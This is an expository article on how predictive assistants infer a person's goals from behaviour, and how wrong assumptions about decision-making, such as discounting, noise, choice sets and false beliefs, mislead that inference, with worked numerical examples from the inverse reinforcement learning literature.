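# When an assistant has the wrong model of how an agent decides

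## What an assistant assumes about the agent it helps

A predictive assistant observes an agent (a decision-maker, usually a person), infers what the agent wants and chooses its help accordingly. Examples include recommendation engines, email programs that suggest replies and some robots that work beside people. The agent seldom states its goals in full, often because it could not, so the assistant has to work them out from the agent's behaviour. To do this it needs an agent model, which is an assumed rule for how goals and circumstances lead to actions.

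What an assistant concludes about an agent depends heavily on how it assumes the agent decides. Suppose someone walks to a café and finds it shut. An assistant that assumes people have full knowledge of their surroundings would conclude that she wanted a walk, as Steinhardt and Evans point out in an essay on inferring preferences from behaviour. An assistant that allows for ignorance could explain the same behaviour more obviously, by concluding that she wanted a drink.

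### One click in a folder tree

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, applied their method to finding the right folder in which to open or save a file. As the user clicks down through the directory, the assistant can offer three shortcuts. After each click, it revises its probabilities for each possible destination, predicts how she will continue from there, and picks the help with the highest expected benefit, which may be no help at all.

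*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the usual definitions of the terms needed to state this exactly. A state is the situation the agent is in, here the folder now open. An action is a move available in that state, and a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function assigns a number to every step, say −1 per click, and the agent wants the total to be as high as possible. For longer tasks, researchers usually add a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 five steps away counts for 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9. The folder example is short enough not to need one. The value Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then does as well as possible.

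The simplest agent model says that the agent always takes the action with the highest value. People misclick and misremember, so many systems use a softer version, the Boltzmann-rational rule:

P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, b)), where the sum runs over every action b available in s.

The agent is more likely to choose better actions, but it could choose any action. The number β sets how reliably it chooses well. When β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows towards infinity, its choices become perfect.

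For example, a directory might have two branches, Work and Home. Invoices and Photos are each three clicks down, Invoices through Work and Clients, and Photos through Home and Albums. A user who wants Invoices can open Work first, for a total of −3, or open Home by mistake, go back up and start again, for −5. With β = 1, the rule gives the right first click a probability of e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁵), or 0.88. If she wants Photos instead, the probability that she opens Work first is 0.12.

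Now the assistant sees her open Work. Fern and colleagues' update multiplies the earlier probability of each goal by the probability of the observed action under that goal, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose she saves photos more often than invoices, so the assistant starts at 30% for Invoices and 70% for Photos. Her click raises the probability of Invoices to 76%, provided β really is 1.

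| β in the agent model | Chance of the right first click | Probability of Invoices after she opens Work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 54% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 76% |
| 3 | 0.998 | 99% |

The assistant can use the same rule to predict her next move. At β = 1 it should expect her to open Clients with a probability of about 70%, averaged over both destinations. It must then choose how to help, and the best choice doesn't always serve the most likely goal. Suppose there is room for one shortcut. A link to Invoices saves her one click if she wants Invoices, and a link to Photos saves her three if she wants Photos and has gone down the wrong branch. The expected savings are 0.76 × 1 = 0.76 clicks for Invoices and 0.24 × 3 = 0.72 for Photos, so the assistant offers Invoices. At β = 0.5 the order reverses and it offers Photos, so a wrong value of β can change which shortcut she sees.

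### Where the formal study came from

Interface designers were weighing the expected benefit of an interruption well before 2014, but according to *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026), their systems counted only the immediate costs and benefits of each intervention. Fern and colleagues (2014) modeled the whole interaction as one sequential decision problem. In their model, the agent has a goal from a finite list. The assistant can't see the goal, but it sees the state and every action. The two take turns acting and receive the same rewards.

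Their definition lets the agent follow any policy, good or bad. In practice the assistant needs an estimate of that policy, so they started from the Boltzmann-rational rule and corrected it with the frequencies of the agent's actual choices. Learning is easier in this setting than it may sound, because the assistant meets the same environment repeatedly and finds out at the end of each episode which goal the agent was pursuing. Its designers also supply the list of possible goals.

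The method worked well in Fern and colleagues' tests. Twelve graduate students played a game of fetching objects across a grid of rooms while the assistant opened doors for them, and the better of two versions removed 55% of the players' actions on average. Opening doors at random would have removed 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have removed 78%. Savings stayed at around half even when players took roundabout routes, so the method tolerates some departure from the best path. But people can do these tasks nearly perfectly with little effort, as Fern and colleagues point out, so this is a very easy test of the assumption that people act almost rationally.

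Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a sequence of actions, and it ordinarily assumes that the person acts as an expert would if nobody were watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a game in which the human and the robot both earn the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is, so the human has a reason to teach the robot.

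"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives the example of a person who makes two office supplies, followed by a robot that can make either ninety of one kind or fifty of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she considered only her own output, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that starts with every preference equally likely, and assumes she is simply making what she values most, would learn only that she prefers paperclips. It would then make ninety of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, her own output is worth 1.00, but the robot infers that she is close to indifferent and makes fifty of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own output and gains 3.2 on the robot's. An agent model therefore needs an assumption about whether a person is just doing the job or showing someone how to do it, because that affects what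 she chooses.

The cooperative game also rests on an assumption about how the human decides. Its solution is the best pair of policies the human and robot could choose if they coordinated perfectly beforehand, so the robot's policy is right only if the human follows hers. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later found a way to solve such games that relaxes the assumption that the human is rational and reduces the computation by an exponential factor.

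According to De Peuter and Kaski in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, both frameworks, along with a later one, take nearly everything about the agent for granted except its reward, and treat any biases it has as known in advance. A bias here is a systematic, rather than random, departure from the choice that would best serve the agent's goals. This description seems slightly unfair to Fern and colleagues, whose assistant does learn the agent's habits. But it learns them over many episodes, and De Peuter and Kaski have in mind an architect designing a single house for a new client, where no earlier episodes exist. Gori and colleagues, surveying the field in 2026, still list a known human policy, or one with a few adjustable numbers, among the assumptions that keep these problems solvable.

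### A wrong number and a wrong form

An agent model is usually a family of rules, one for each setting of parameters such as β that the assistant is prepared to consider. The model can be wrong in two ways. In a parameter error, some setting in the family reproduces the agent's decision process exactly, but the assistant is using a different one. In a structural error, or misspecification, no setting in the family reproduces it. Reproducing the process means matching its whole mapping from goals and circumstances to probabilities of actions. Matching only the actions seen so far is not enough, since a wrong rule paired with a wrong goal can also produce them.

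The statistical version of this definition comes from Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, which illustrates it with a straight line fitted to plentiful data from a curve. The best line depends on which stretch of the curve the data cover, and it fails on the other stretches. More data of the right kind will usually fix a parameter error, but it cannot fix this one because the model family, here straight lines, contains no correct answer.

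A theorem of Fern and colleagues limits how many mistakes an assistant can expect to make when its model of the agent has the right form but the wrong starting probabilities. The theorem covers a restricted version of their problem, in which the assistant proposes one action per turn and the agent accepts any proposal that suits its goal. If the assistant starts with all N goals equally likely, the agent will reject at most log₂ N proposals, or ten for 1,024 folders, because each rejection removes at least half of the remaining probability. If the assistant starts from another inaccurate guess about which goals are common, the expected number of rejections is also bounded. That bound rises with the KL divergence between the true distribution of goals and the guess (a measure of how badly one distribution predicts data drawn from another, zero when they are equal).

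That guarantee depends entirely on the agent model. The assistant eliminates every goal under which the observed action would have been unacceptable. If the user does even one thing that the model rules out for her real goal, the assistant eliminates that goal, and the procedure has no way to restore it.

Whether an agent's bias is a parameter to estimate or a source of structural error depends on what the assistant's model allows for. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to write a paper. Each day she can wait or work, and working has a utility of −1. Finishing brings a reward whose size the assistant is trying to infer. Alice cares about the paper but puts it off. One assistant assumes that she plans optimally apart from random noise of unknown strength. A second also allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which rewards lose value steeply over the first short delay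 and more gently afterwards, so that starting tomorrow always looks better than starting today. After six days of waiting, the first assistant is very confident that finishing is worth too little to Alice to justify the work. The second, which can estimate her tendency to procrastinate, never reaches that conclusion. The first assistant's error is structural because increasing the noise in its model can make Alice's predicted behavior more erratic but can't represent procrastination.

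The same distinction applies to an ordinary discount rate. If the assistant estimates γ as 0.95 when the true value is 0.8, it has made a parameter error, which further observation may correct. If it instead fixes γ at 0.95, its family has no correct member, so the error is structural by the definition above, even though only one number is wrong. Assuming no discounting amounts to fixing γ at 1. Skalse and Abate call a wrong fixed rate a misspecified parameter. This is consistent with calling the error structural, because they count a model as misspecified whenever the assumed function from rewards to behaviour differs from the true one.

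One response is to have the assistant consider a wider family of agent models. De Peuter and Kaski's agent model has unknown parameters for biases as well as for the reward, and their assistant estimates both while planning its advice around the agent's likely response. This turns some errors in the model's structure into errors in its parameters. But any family leaves something out, and a wider one can make it harder to tell whether an agent has an unusual goal or is pursuing an ordinary one in an unusual way.

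### When several goals fit equally well

Even a perfect agent model may leave the goal undetermined. Adding 10 to the value of every option in the folder tree leaves the Boltzmann-rational probabilities unchanged, because the same factor appears in the numerator and denominator and cancels. Skalse and Abate call this partial identifiability. Two different reward functions produce exactly the same policy, so no amount of observed behaviour can distinguish them.

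The ambiguity is often harmless. For the standard agent models, Skalse and Abate prove that any reward function consistent with the agent's policy will work if the assistant uses it in the environment where it learned it, but they can't guarantee this for a new environment. Suppose a user always opens the Invoices folder, but only to get a letter template. While the template stays there, an assistant that has learned "she wants Invoices" will help her as well as one that has learned "she wants the template". If a colleague moves the template, the first assistant will keep sending her to the wrong folder.

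## What an assistant infers when none of its candidate models is right

When an assistant misreads someone, watching her for longer can make matters worse if its agent model has the wrong form, because the assistant grows ever more certain of a false conclusion. An example with two options and one unknown number shows how.

### One unit now or three tomorrow

An agent repeatedly chooses between 1 unit of reward now and an item that arrives tomorrow. The item is worth R units to the agent, and the assistant is trying to work out R. In truth R is 3. But when the agent decides, it multiplies tomorrow's rewards by 0.25, so the item counts for only 0.75. The agent follows the Boltzmann-rational rule with β = 2, which gives

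P(later) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × (0.25 × 3 − 1))) = 1 / (1 + e^0.5) ≈ 0.38.

By its own reward function the item is three times as good, yet the agent takes the single unit 62% of the time.

Suppose the assistant knows that β is 2 but assumes that the agent doesn't discount. Its model gives P(later) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × (R − 1))), which equals 0.38 when R is 0.75. So the assistant concludes that the item is worth less to the agent than the unit, which reverses the agent's ranking.

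The assistant also becomes sure of this quickly. Without discounting, an agent with R = 3 would pick the item 98% of the time and the unit 1.8% of the time. Each time the real agent takes the unit, the odds of 0.75 against 3 rise by a factor of about 35. Each time it waits for the item, they fall by a factor of only 2.6. If the assistant began with the two values equally likely, the most likely result of five choices, three units and two items, gives odds of about 6,000 to 1 for the wrong answer. Averaged on a logarithmic scale over everything the agent might do, the odds are about 10,000 to 1 after five choices and about 100 million to 1 after ten.

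Calling the assistant's answer wrong assumes that the 0.25 is part of the agent's decision process and not its goals. If the agent really cares a quarter as much about tomorrow as about today, taking the unit now is right for it. The agent's behaviour may not show which is the case. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) describes perfectly patient agents who estimate future rewards by running noisy but unbiased simulations and combining the results with their prior expectations. This pulls their estimates towards the average of those expectations, so they choose as if they discounted the future.

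### Why more data leads to the closest wrong answer

The update from the folder example is Bayes' rule. After each observed action, it multiplies the odds between any two hypotheses by the ratio of the action's probabilities under the two hypotheses. After n actions, the log odds therefore equal their starting value plus n times the average log ratio. As n grows, that average converges to the difference between the two hypotheses' KL divergences from the agent's real behaviour, so the odds in favour of the closer hypothesis grow roughly as exp(n × difference).

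For a choice between two options, if the agent really picks the later one with probability p and a hypothesis predicts q, the divergence is

KL = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

In the example, p is 0.38. With R = 0.75, the assistant's model also predicts 0.38, so the divergence is zero. With R = 3, it predicts 0.98, and the divergence is 1.85. Five choices give odds of exp(5 × 1.85), which is the 10,000 to 1 above. This argument holds even if neither hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule raises the probability of whichever candidate comes closest, and it cannot favour an explanation that the assistant never considered.

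Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior (the probabilities an assistant gives its hypotheses after seeing the data) ends up confined to the hypotheses closest to the truth in KL divergence. Several hypotheses can be equally close, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles down among them, so an assistant with two equally close wrong explanations may keep wavering. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which the posterior does converge on a single point, still without assuming that the model is true.

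Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to much richer families of hypotheses. Their theorem requires independent observations from one fixed source, enough starting probability near the closest hypothesis, and a family that isn't too complex. They also describe a case where the error is harmless. Under their conditions, a statistician who fits a curve to noisy data still recovers the right curve even if she wrongly assumes that the noise follows a bell curve. When an assistant ignores discounting, the error does matter, because it directly affects the number the assistant is trying to estimate.

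What someone does today usually depends on what she did yesterday. In *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, Shalizi (2009) proved that, for such sequences, each hypothesis loses probability exponentially, at a rate equal to its KL divergence per observation minus the smallest divergence any candidate achieves. He compares this to natural selection, with success in predicting as fitness. The hypothesis that predicts best takes over even if it is a poor one. The theorem needs further conditions that link the starting probabilities to the process that produces the data. With his methods, at least, no choice of starting probabilities seems to guarantee convergence by itself.

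The posterior also keeps narrowing as data accumulate, but its width is a poor guide to how wrong it might be. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, give the example of an analyst who estimates an average from data whose spread she assumes to be 1. If the true spread is 3, her 95% interval will contain the true average only about 49% of the time, and this figure approaches zero as the true spread grows. This is a mild case because her interval at least has the right centre, whereas the interval of an assistant that ignores discounting closes in on 0.75. Giving each observation less than its full weight would slow the narrowing but would not change which hypothesis is closest.

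All these theorems assume that the assistant only observes the agent. In practice, an assistant's suggestions affect what the agent does next, and so change what the assistant sees. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study learners whose actions shape their data, and point out that the learner's behaviour sometimes fails to converge.

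### How this differs from a wrong number

An assistant whose model has the right form but a wrong parameter value also infers a false value of R. Suppose it knows about the discount of 0.25 but believes that β is 4 when it is 2. To match the 38%, it needs 4 × (0.25R − 1) = −0.5, so it fits R = 3.5. That is too high, but it still makes the item better than the unit, so the assistant keeps the agent's ranking.

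A large enough parameter error does reverse it. With the right discount, the fitted value is 4 − 2/β, where β is the value the assistant assumes. This falls below 1 when β is below 2/3. An assistant that thinks the agent chooses almost at random will infer a strong preference for the unit from the agent's slight lean towards it. If the assistant ignores discounting, the fitted value is 1 − 0.5/β.

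| β the assistant assumes | Fitted R with the right discount | Fitted R with no discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 (true value) | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.875 |

With no discounting, the fitted R is below 1 for every finite β, so the assistant could not recover the agent's ranking by estimating β more carefully. It would have to change the form of its model.

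Structural errors are not always worse than parameter errors. Fixing the discount at 0.5 instead of 0.25 is also a structural error, yet with β = 2 the assistant fits R = 1.5 and keeps the ranking. The ranking reverses only if the assistant assumes a discount above 0.75. The harm depends on how far the wrong assumption moves the estimate, and whether the value of something else the agent cares about lies between the true value and the estimate.

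The closest wrong answer also depends on which situations the assistant observes, just as the slope in Steinhardt's example of fitting a straight line to a curve depends on which points are observed. Suppose the agent sometimes chooses between 1 unit tomorrow and the item tomorrow. It discounts both by the same factor, to 0.25 and 0.75, and picks the item 73% of the time. An assistant that ignores discounting treats this as the same choice as before, because delay makes no difference in its model. If half of its data come from each kind of choice, it sees the item picked 55% of the time overall and fits R = 1.11, which correctly ranks the item above 1 unit. If only a tenth of the data come from choices where both rewards arrive tomorrow, it fits R = 0.82 and gets the ranking wrong. The ranking switches when those choices make up about 35% of the data. On either side of that point, the assistant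 will grow confident in its ranking if it sees enough choices, whether or not the ranking is right.

A commenter on Steinhardt's essay objected that a capable learner wouldn't keep fitting a straight line, but would try other kinds of curve until one fitted. The objection is fair when the misfit is visible, as it is in the mixed data, where the assistant expects 55% for both kinds of choice and sees 38% and 73%. But if the agent only ever chooses between now and tomorrow, R = 0.75 without discounting predicts its choices perfectly, so the learner would have no reason to look for another model.

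### Procrastination and its rival explanations

The same thing can happen with a more realistic agent. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, Alice is a procrastinator with nine days to write a paper. The reward for finishing shrinks very slightly with each day of delay, so a perfectly rational person would write the paper on the first day or not at all. Under the "Optimal" model, which doesn't allow for procrastination, Alice's waiting is therefore strong evidence that she doesn't find the paper worth writing.

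Then Alice writes the paper on the last possible day. The assistant's average estimate of the reward returns only to roughly where it started, so after nine days of watching, it has learned almost nothing about how much the paper matters to her. With the "Optimal" model, the assistant can explain the whole sequence only by assuming that her choices were very noisy, and noisy choices are weak evidence of what anyone wants. Any help it gave on the seventh day would have rested on its worst estimate. The "Possibly Discounting" model, which allows for hyperbolic discounting, avoids the mistake, and Steinhardt and Evans expect the gap between the two models to widen with longer deadlines.

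This demonstrates the problem well but makes the solution look easier than it is. Alice is imaginary, and the second model includes the explanation her inventors had in mind. Real procrastinators might delay for other reasons. Chebolu and Dayan simulated several, including ordinary discounting, discounting that is inconsistent over time, and waiting in case a more interesting task turns up. An assistant that allows only for hyperbolic discounting could misread someone who is waiting for a more interesting task. Researchers have also simulated the effects of many other biases on reward inference.

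An assistant can also make the opposite mistake of seeing a bias that isn't there. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, consider an observer who knows when people complete a task but not how much trouble it was on each day. Someone who delays may be putting off an unpleasant job, or may be sensibly waiting for a day when it is less trouble. The observer wants to estimate present bias, the extra weight people put on immediate rewards, as a number that is 1 for someone without the bias and lower for someone with it.

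In one of Heidhues and Strack's examples, a person has thirty days to pay a parking fine. The example compares someone with no present bias to someone with a present bias of 0.8 who faces a somewhat different range of daily costs. Each day, the two people's chances of paying, if they haven't already, differ by less than half a percentage point, and on the final day both chances are just above 73%. So a rush at the deadline, which some researchers have taken as a sign of procrastination, doesn't show which of these two people has the present bias.

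The next example is closer to structural error. The person has no present bias and has five days to complete a task whose payoff varies uniformly within a fixed range. The observer knows the exact chance of completion on each day and the true average and spread of the payoffs, but assumes the wrong shape for their distribution. The estimate of present bias then ranges from about 0.56 to 0.82, depending on which standard shape the observer picks, so a perfectly consistent person looks like a procrastinator. The wrong shape can fit almost as well as the true one. The average log-likelihood per task is −1.59186 for the true shape and −1.59187 for a bell curve, so an observer comparing the two would need well over 100,000 completed tasks to reach odds of 20 to 1 for the true shape.

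Heidhues and Strack prove that this is a general problem. Suppose a person either foresees her own present bias perfectly or doesn't foresee it at all, and her chance of finishing never falls as the deadline approaches. Then for any degree of present bias, including none, there is some distribution of payoffs that would make her behaviour consistent with it. Their result assumes that the payoffs come from the same distribution every day, which should make the observer's job easier. It can help if the observer also learns how much the person would pay each day to keep her options open. In the five-day example, this reveals essentially nothing about her present bias, but with twenty days it can allow a close estimate, provided the observer already knows her long-run discount rate.

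### Ninety-nine dull days

Steinhardt and Evans argue that an assistant that predicts someone's actions well can't be trusted to know her goals. Their example is a person who spends 99 days on a boring task in order to achieve something important on day 100. An assistant that thinks she enjoys boring tasks will predict her correctly on 99 days out of 100. One that understands her goal perfectly will be right every time. But if it understands the goal and is slightly wrong about how she pursues it, two wrong predictions will make it less accurate than the first assistant.

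The wrong goal can still score higher when the score takes account of confidence. Suppose the "enjoys boring tasks" model gives another dull day a probability of 99% every day, and so gives only 1% to what actually happens on day 100. Suppose the model with the right goal gives 90% to whatever she really does each day, because it is unsure of her routine. Over the hundred days, the data favour the wrong goal by about 140 to 1. To match it, the model with the right goal would have to give her actual behaviour a probability of about 95% each day. Longer plans make this harder, because the small daily losses add up while the decisive day still comes only once.

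That day may not even be in the data. As Steinhardt and Evans point out, online services mostly record short snapshots of many people, and even when they follow someone for years, they record only what she does online. A student's log might show her reading course notes most evenings but leave out the exam she passed and the internship it led to. An assistant working from that log would have little reason to think she was reading for anything but pleasure.

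The error shows up when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appears on day 50, the person will take it, but the assistant that thinks she likes boring tasks will expect her to carry on. So even a designer who cares only about prediction has a reason to get the goal right, if the assistant will have to predict behaviour in new situations. The assistant in the earlier example, which fitted R = 0.75 from choices between now and tomorrow, would make the same kind of mistake. When both rewards arrive tomorrow, it expects the agent to pick the item 38% of the time, but the agent picks it 73% of the time.

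Steinhardt and Evans raise an objection to their own example. Real behaviour is much richer than doing or not doing the dull task. A student who wants to pass an exam will concentrate on the topics likely to come up and do practice papers, unlike someone who just likes reading. An assistant that understood the goal could predict these details, so over many observations it should predict better than one that didn't. They call this objection reasonable, but reply that a similar expectation has failed before. Linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree-like structure, so researchers expected language models built around such trees to predict the next word best. Models that mostly ignored the trees and used the preceding few words did better. The trees seem to matter mainly in uncommon sentences, so getting them right added little to the average score.

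This reply is an analogy, and Steinhardt and Evans claim only that something similar is plausible for reward inference. It shows that a model with the right structure can do worse than a cruder one, but not that it usually will. The objection seems strongest where the assistant records fine detail and the person's goal affects a lot of it, and weakest where the assistant has only a list of clicks. As a partial remedy, Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as what happens on day 100, and working hardest to get those right.

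A system trained only to predict might also learn the underlying mechanism without anyone building it in. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes a way to test this for foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data for use in many tasks. The test repeatedly fits the model to small artificial datasets that obey a known mechanism, then checks whether the model extends them as the mechanism would. For instance, a model that has learned Newton's laws from planetary orbits should tend to extend the data in ways that fit those laws. Accurate orbit predictions alone would not show that it had learned them, which supports Steinhardt and Evans's point.

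Steinhardt makes a related point, that calling a hidden variable in a model "utility" doesn't make it what people want. A shop might fit a model with such a variable to predict which drinks its customers buy. If the model leaves out the weather, the fitted utilities will absorb its effects, perhaps by making customers seem more indifferent between hot and cold drinks than they are. Two learners may also agree on every prediction but use different hidden variables. *Natural Latents*, a mathematical post on the AI Alignment Forum, examines when one learner's variables can be worked out from the other's.

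His proposed standard is to judge a model by its predictions across a wide range of situations, including ones that haven't happened. That would catch both the assistant that ignores discounting and the one that thinks the student enjoys boring tasks. Steinhardt and Evans doubt that this is enough. They describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a completely effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or assumes he would relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking accurately predicts his behavior in many real and hypothetical situations. Most people would still hesitate to say that he values it, and wouldn't want an assistant to offer him cigarettes at random moments. They base this judgment on experience of addiction, which is hard to write into a model as a formal assumption. Steinhardt and Evans mention the idea of predicting what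 a person would choose after long thought, expert advice or a trial period, and treating those choices as a better guide to his values. An assistant that did this would still have to make an assumption about how people decide, namely that reflection brings their choices closer to what they want.

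## Which false assumptions mislead, and how

Steinhardt and Evans's assistant misread Alice because it was wrong about how she weighed the future. Weighing results that arrive at different times is one step in making a decision. An agent also has to think of some options, judge what situation it is in, predict where each option would lead, and decide how much the results are worth. An assistant can be wrong about any of these steps, and what it wrongly concludes about the agent's goals depends on which one.

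| What the assistant gets wrong | What is really happening | What the assistant may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Which options the agent considers | A shopper doesn't notice the cheaper packet | She likes expensive packaging |
| What the agent thinks its situation is | A pilot thinks her craft is level when it is tilting | She wants to fly at an angle |
| What the agent thinks its actions do | A pilot underestimates gravity and brakes too late | She doesn't mind landing hard |
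| How likely the agent thinks each result is | An optimist crosses thin ice to reach a prize | She doesn't mind falling in |
| How the agent values results | Someone who hates losing turns down a good bet | She has little use for the money |
| How the agent adds results up | A tourist judges a trip by its best day | She doesn't mind the dull days |
| How far ahead the agent looks | A walker takes a small reward nearby without seeing a larger one further on | She prefers the small reward |

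An assistant can also be wrong about whether the agent is trying to teach it, as in the earlier example of the person making office supplies. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats it as well known that the standard agent models are misspecified in most applications, and says there had been little research on this.

### Options the agent never considered

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper buying peanuts. The shop has an expensive packet with flashy packaging and a cheaper, plain one that contains more peanuts. She notices only the flashy packet, so she buys it. An assistant that thinks she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

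An agent's choice set is the set of options it actually chooses between. The sum in the Boltzmann-rational rule should run over only these options. If the assistant includes packets the shopper never saw, it treats her as having rejected them.

Suppose the flashy packet costs $3 and the plain one $2, and the assistant thinks each extra dollar either lowers the shopper's reward by one unit or raises it by one. With β = 1, a shopper who saw both packets would buy the $3 one 27% of the time if she preferred low prices and 73% of the time if she preferred high ones. An assistant that assumes she saw both, and starts out 80% sure that she prefers low prices, will be 60% sure after she buys the $3 packet once, 35% after two purchases and 17% after three. But the real shopper considered only the flashy packet and would have bought it whatever she preferred, so her purchases are no evidence either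 way and the assistant should have stayed 80% sure.

If she came home with something that wasn't on the assistant's list, the assistant would know its list was wrong and could fall back on some safe default. Freedman and colleagues therefore concentrate on errors the assistant wouldn't notice, where the agent's choice is on both the agent's list and the assistant's. They simulated agents in four 20-by-20 grids with patches of lava. Each agent demonstrated the best route on its list, and the assistant inferred how much the agent minded lava and how much it minded taking time. For each type of error, they drew six pairs of lists at random in each grid.

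They measured the harm as regret, which is how much worse the assistant did, by the agent's real preferences, than it would have with the right list. Regret is negative when an error happens to help. For scale, reaching the goal square was worth 2.

| The assistant's list, compared with the agent's | Did the agent have the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves some options out | Yes | 0.04 |
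| Adds some options | Yes | −0.04 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds some options | No | 0.23 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every type of error, so most of the time the wrong list didn't change what the assistant did.

When the agent had the best option, the average for lists that only left options out is the exact opposite of the average for lists that only added options. This follows from a theorem by Freedman and colleagues. Suppose the agent would choose the same option from either of two lists. If the agent has the long list and the assistant assumes the short one, the assistant does worse by some amount than it would if it assumed the right list. If the lists are swapped, the assistant does better by the same amount, because the agent's choice is unchanged and the right and wrong conclusions are swapped. So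 if both arrangements are equally likely, the errors cancel on average.

In practice the errors probably won't cancel, because an assistant that lists everything a shop sells will nearly always credit the shopper with too many options and hardly ever with too few. What people consider also depends on what they want. *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification* (2024), a paper on estimating preferences when nobody knows which options each person considered, warns against assuming that those options are independent of the person's preferences. The assumption fails, for instance, if people rule out everything that lacks a feature they want. A vegetarian who never looks at the meat counter reveals something about her preferences by not looking, and an assistant that simply deletes meat from her options will miss it.

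A wrong list also affects how sure the assistant becomes. Freedman and colleagues report that, when the agent had the best option, lists that were too short made the assistant overconfident and lists that were too long made it underconfident. The effect seems to be reversed with the prices above. Picking a $2 packet over a $3 one is 2.7 to 1 evidence that a shopper prefers low prices, and the evidence rises to 7.4 to 1 if she also turned down a $4 packet. An assistant that didn't know about the $4 packet would therefore be less sure than it should be. The direction may depend on the task.

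### Learning the opposite of the truth

Average regret was by far the highest when each list had options missing from the other and the agent didn't have the best option. That average is rough, because a single case with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half of the total. An example from Freedman and colleagues shows how such cases arise. Both routes open to the agent were long and crossed a lot of lava, and the agent took the one with slightly less. The other routes on the assistant's list were shorter and had less lava, so the agent had chosen the worst route on that list. The assistant concluded that the agent wanted to walk as far as possible through as much lava as possible.

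The same thing can happen when the shopper buys peanuts. Suppose she compares a $4 packet with a $5 one and buys the cheaper. Her choice is evidence of 2.7 to 1 that she prefers low prices. If the assistant thinks she was choosing between packets at $2, $3 and $4, it will take her purchase as evidence of 7.4 to 1 that she prefers high prices. If its list also includes the $5 packet, it will still wrongly take her purchase as evidence that she prefers high prices, but only by 2.7 to 1, because it knows she turned down a more expensive packet.

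This is mainly why Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a long list when the choice set is uncertain. A list that includes everything the agent considered will usually contain something worse than its choice, which stops the assistant from drawing the most extreme conclusion. They also suggest the assistant could look for choices that seem implausible given its list, and ask the person what she was choosing between.

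The advice is reasonable, but a list that is too long can also mislead, as it did in the original peanuts mistake. The protection also depends on the agent having considered at least two options. If the shopper saw only the flashy packet, that packet could still be the worst item on even the longest list. Freedman and colleagues add that extra options tended to help when the agent had the best option. But the average benefit was 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.49 over 24 cases, too small to tell apart from zero, so the reason to use a long list is to avoid rare disasters.

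Another of their experiments shows that a long list can do serious harm. In a fifth grid, the agent considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the place where you stop. The best route avoided the lava altogether and never reached the goal. The assistant's list included that route, so the assistant assumed the agent had rejected it. The regret was 0.67, nearly three times the average for lists with this kind of error.

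### False beliefs about the world

An agent can know all its options and still choose badly because it is wrong about the facts. *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (Reddy, 2022) gives the example of someone flying a camera drone to look for a herd of animals. She works out where the drone is from the picture. If she misjudges its position, or how it responds to the joystick, she may steer it away from the herd. An assistant that assumes she is right about both could conclude that she wanted to go wherever the drone went.

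Skalse and Abate prove that, for the standard agent models and some goals, a false assumption about what the agent expects its actions to do is enough to produce a reward function that leads to the wrong behaviour.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) treats an agent's poor actions as ones that would be good if the world worked the way the agent mistakenly thinks it does. Using tasks whose goals the assistant already knows, the method searches for a set of physical rules under which the agent's actions would have made sense. It still assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational, but it values each action by what the agent expects the action to do. The assistant can then use the physical rules it found to interpret the agent's actions when it doesn't know the goal.

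The assistant needs to see the agent do several different tasks, because with only one it could explain anything the agent does by supposing that the agent expects every action to lead straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues also found that it helped in some cases to assume that the agent's imagined physics resembles the real physics.

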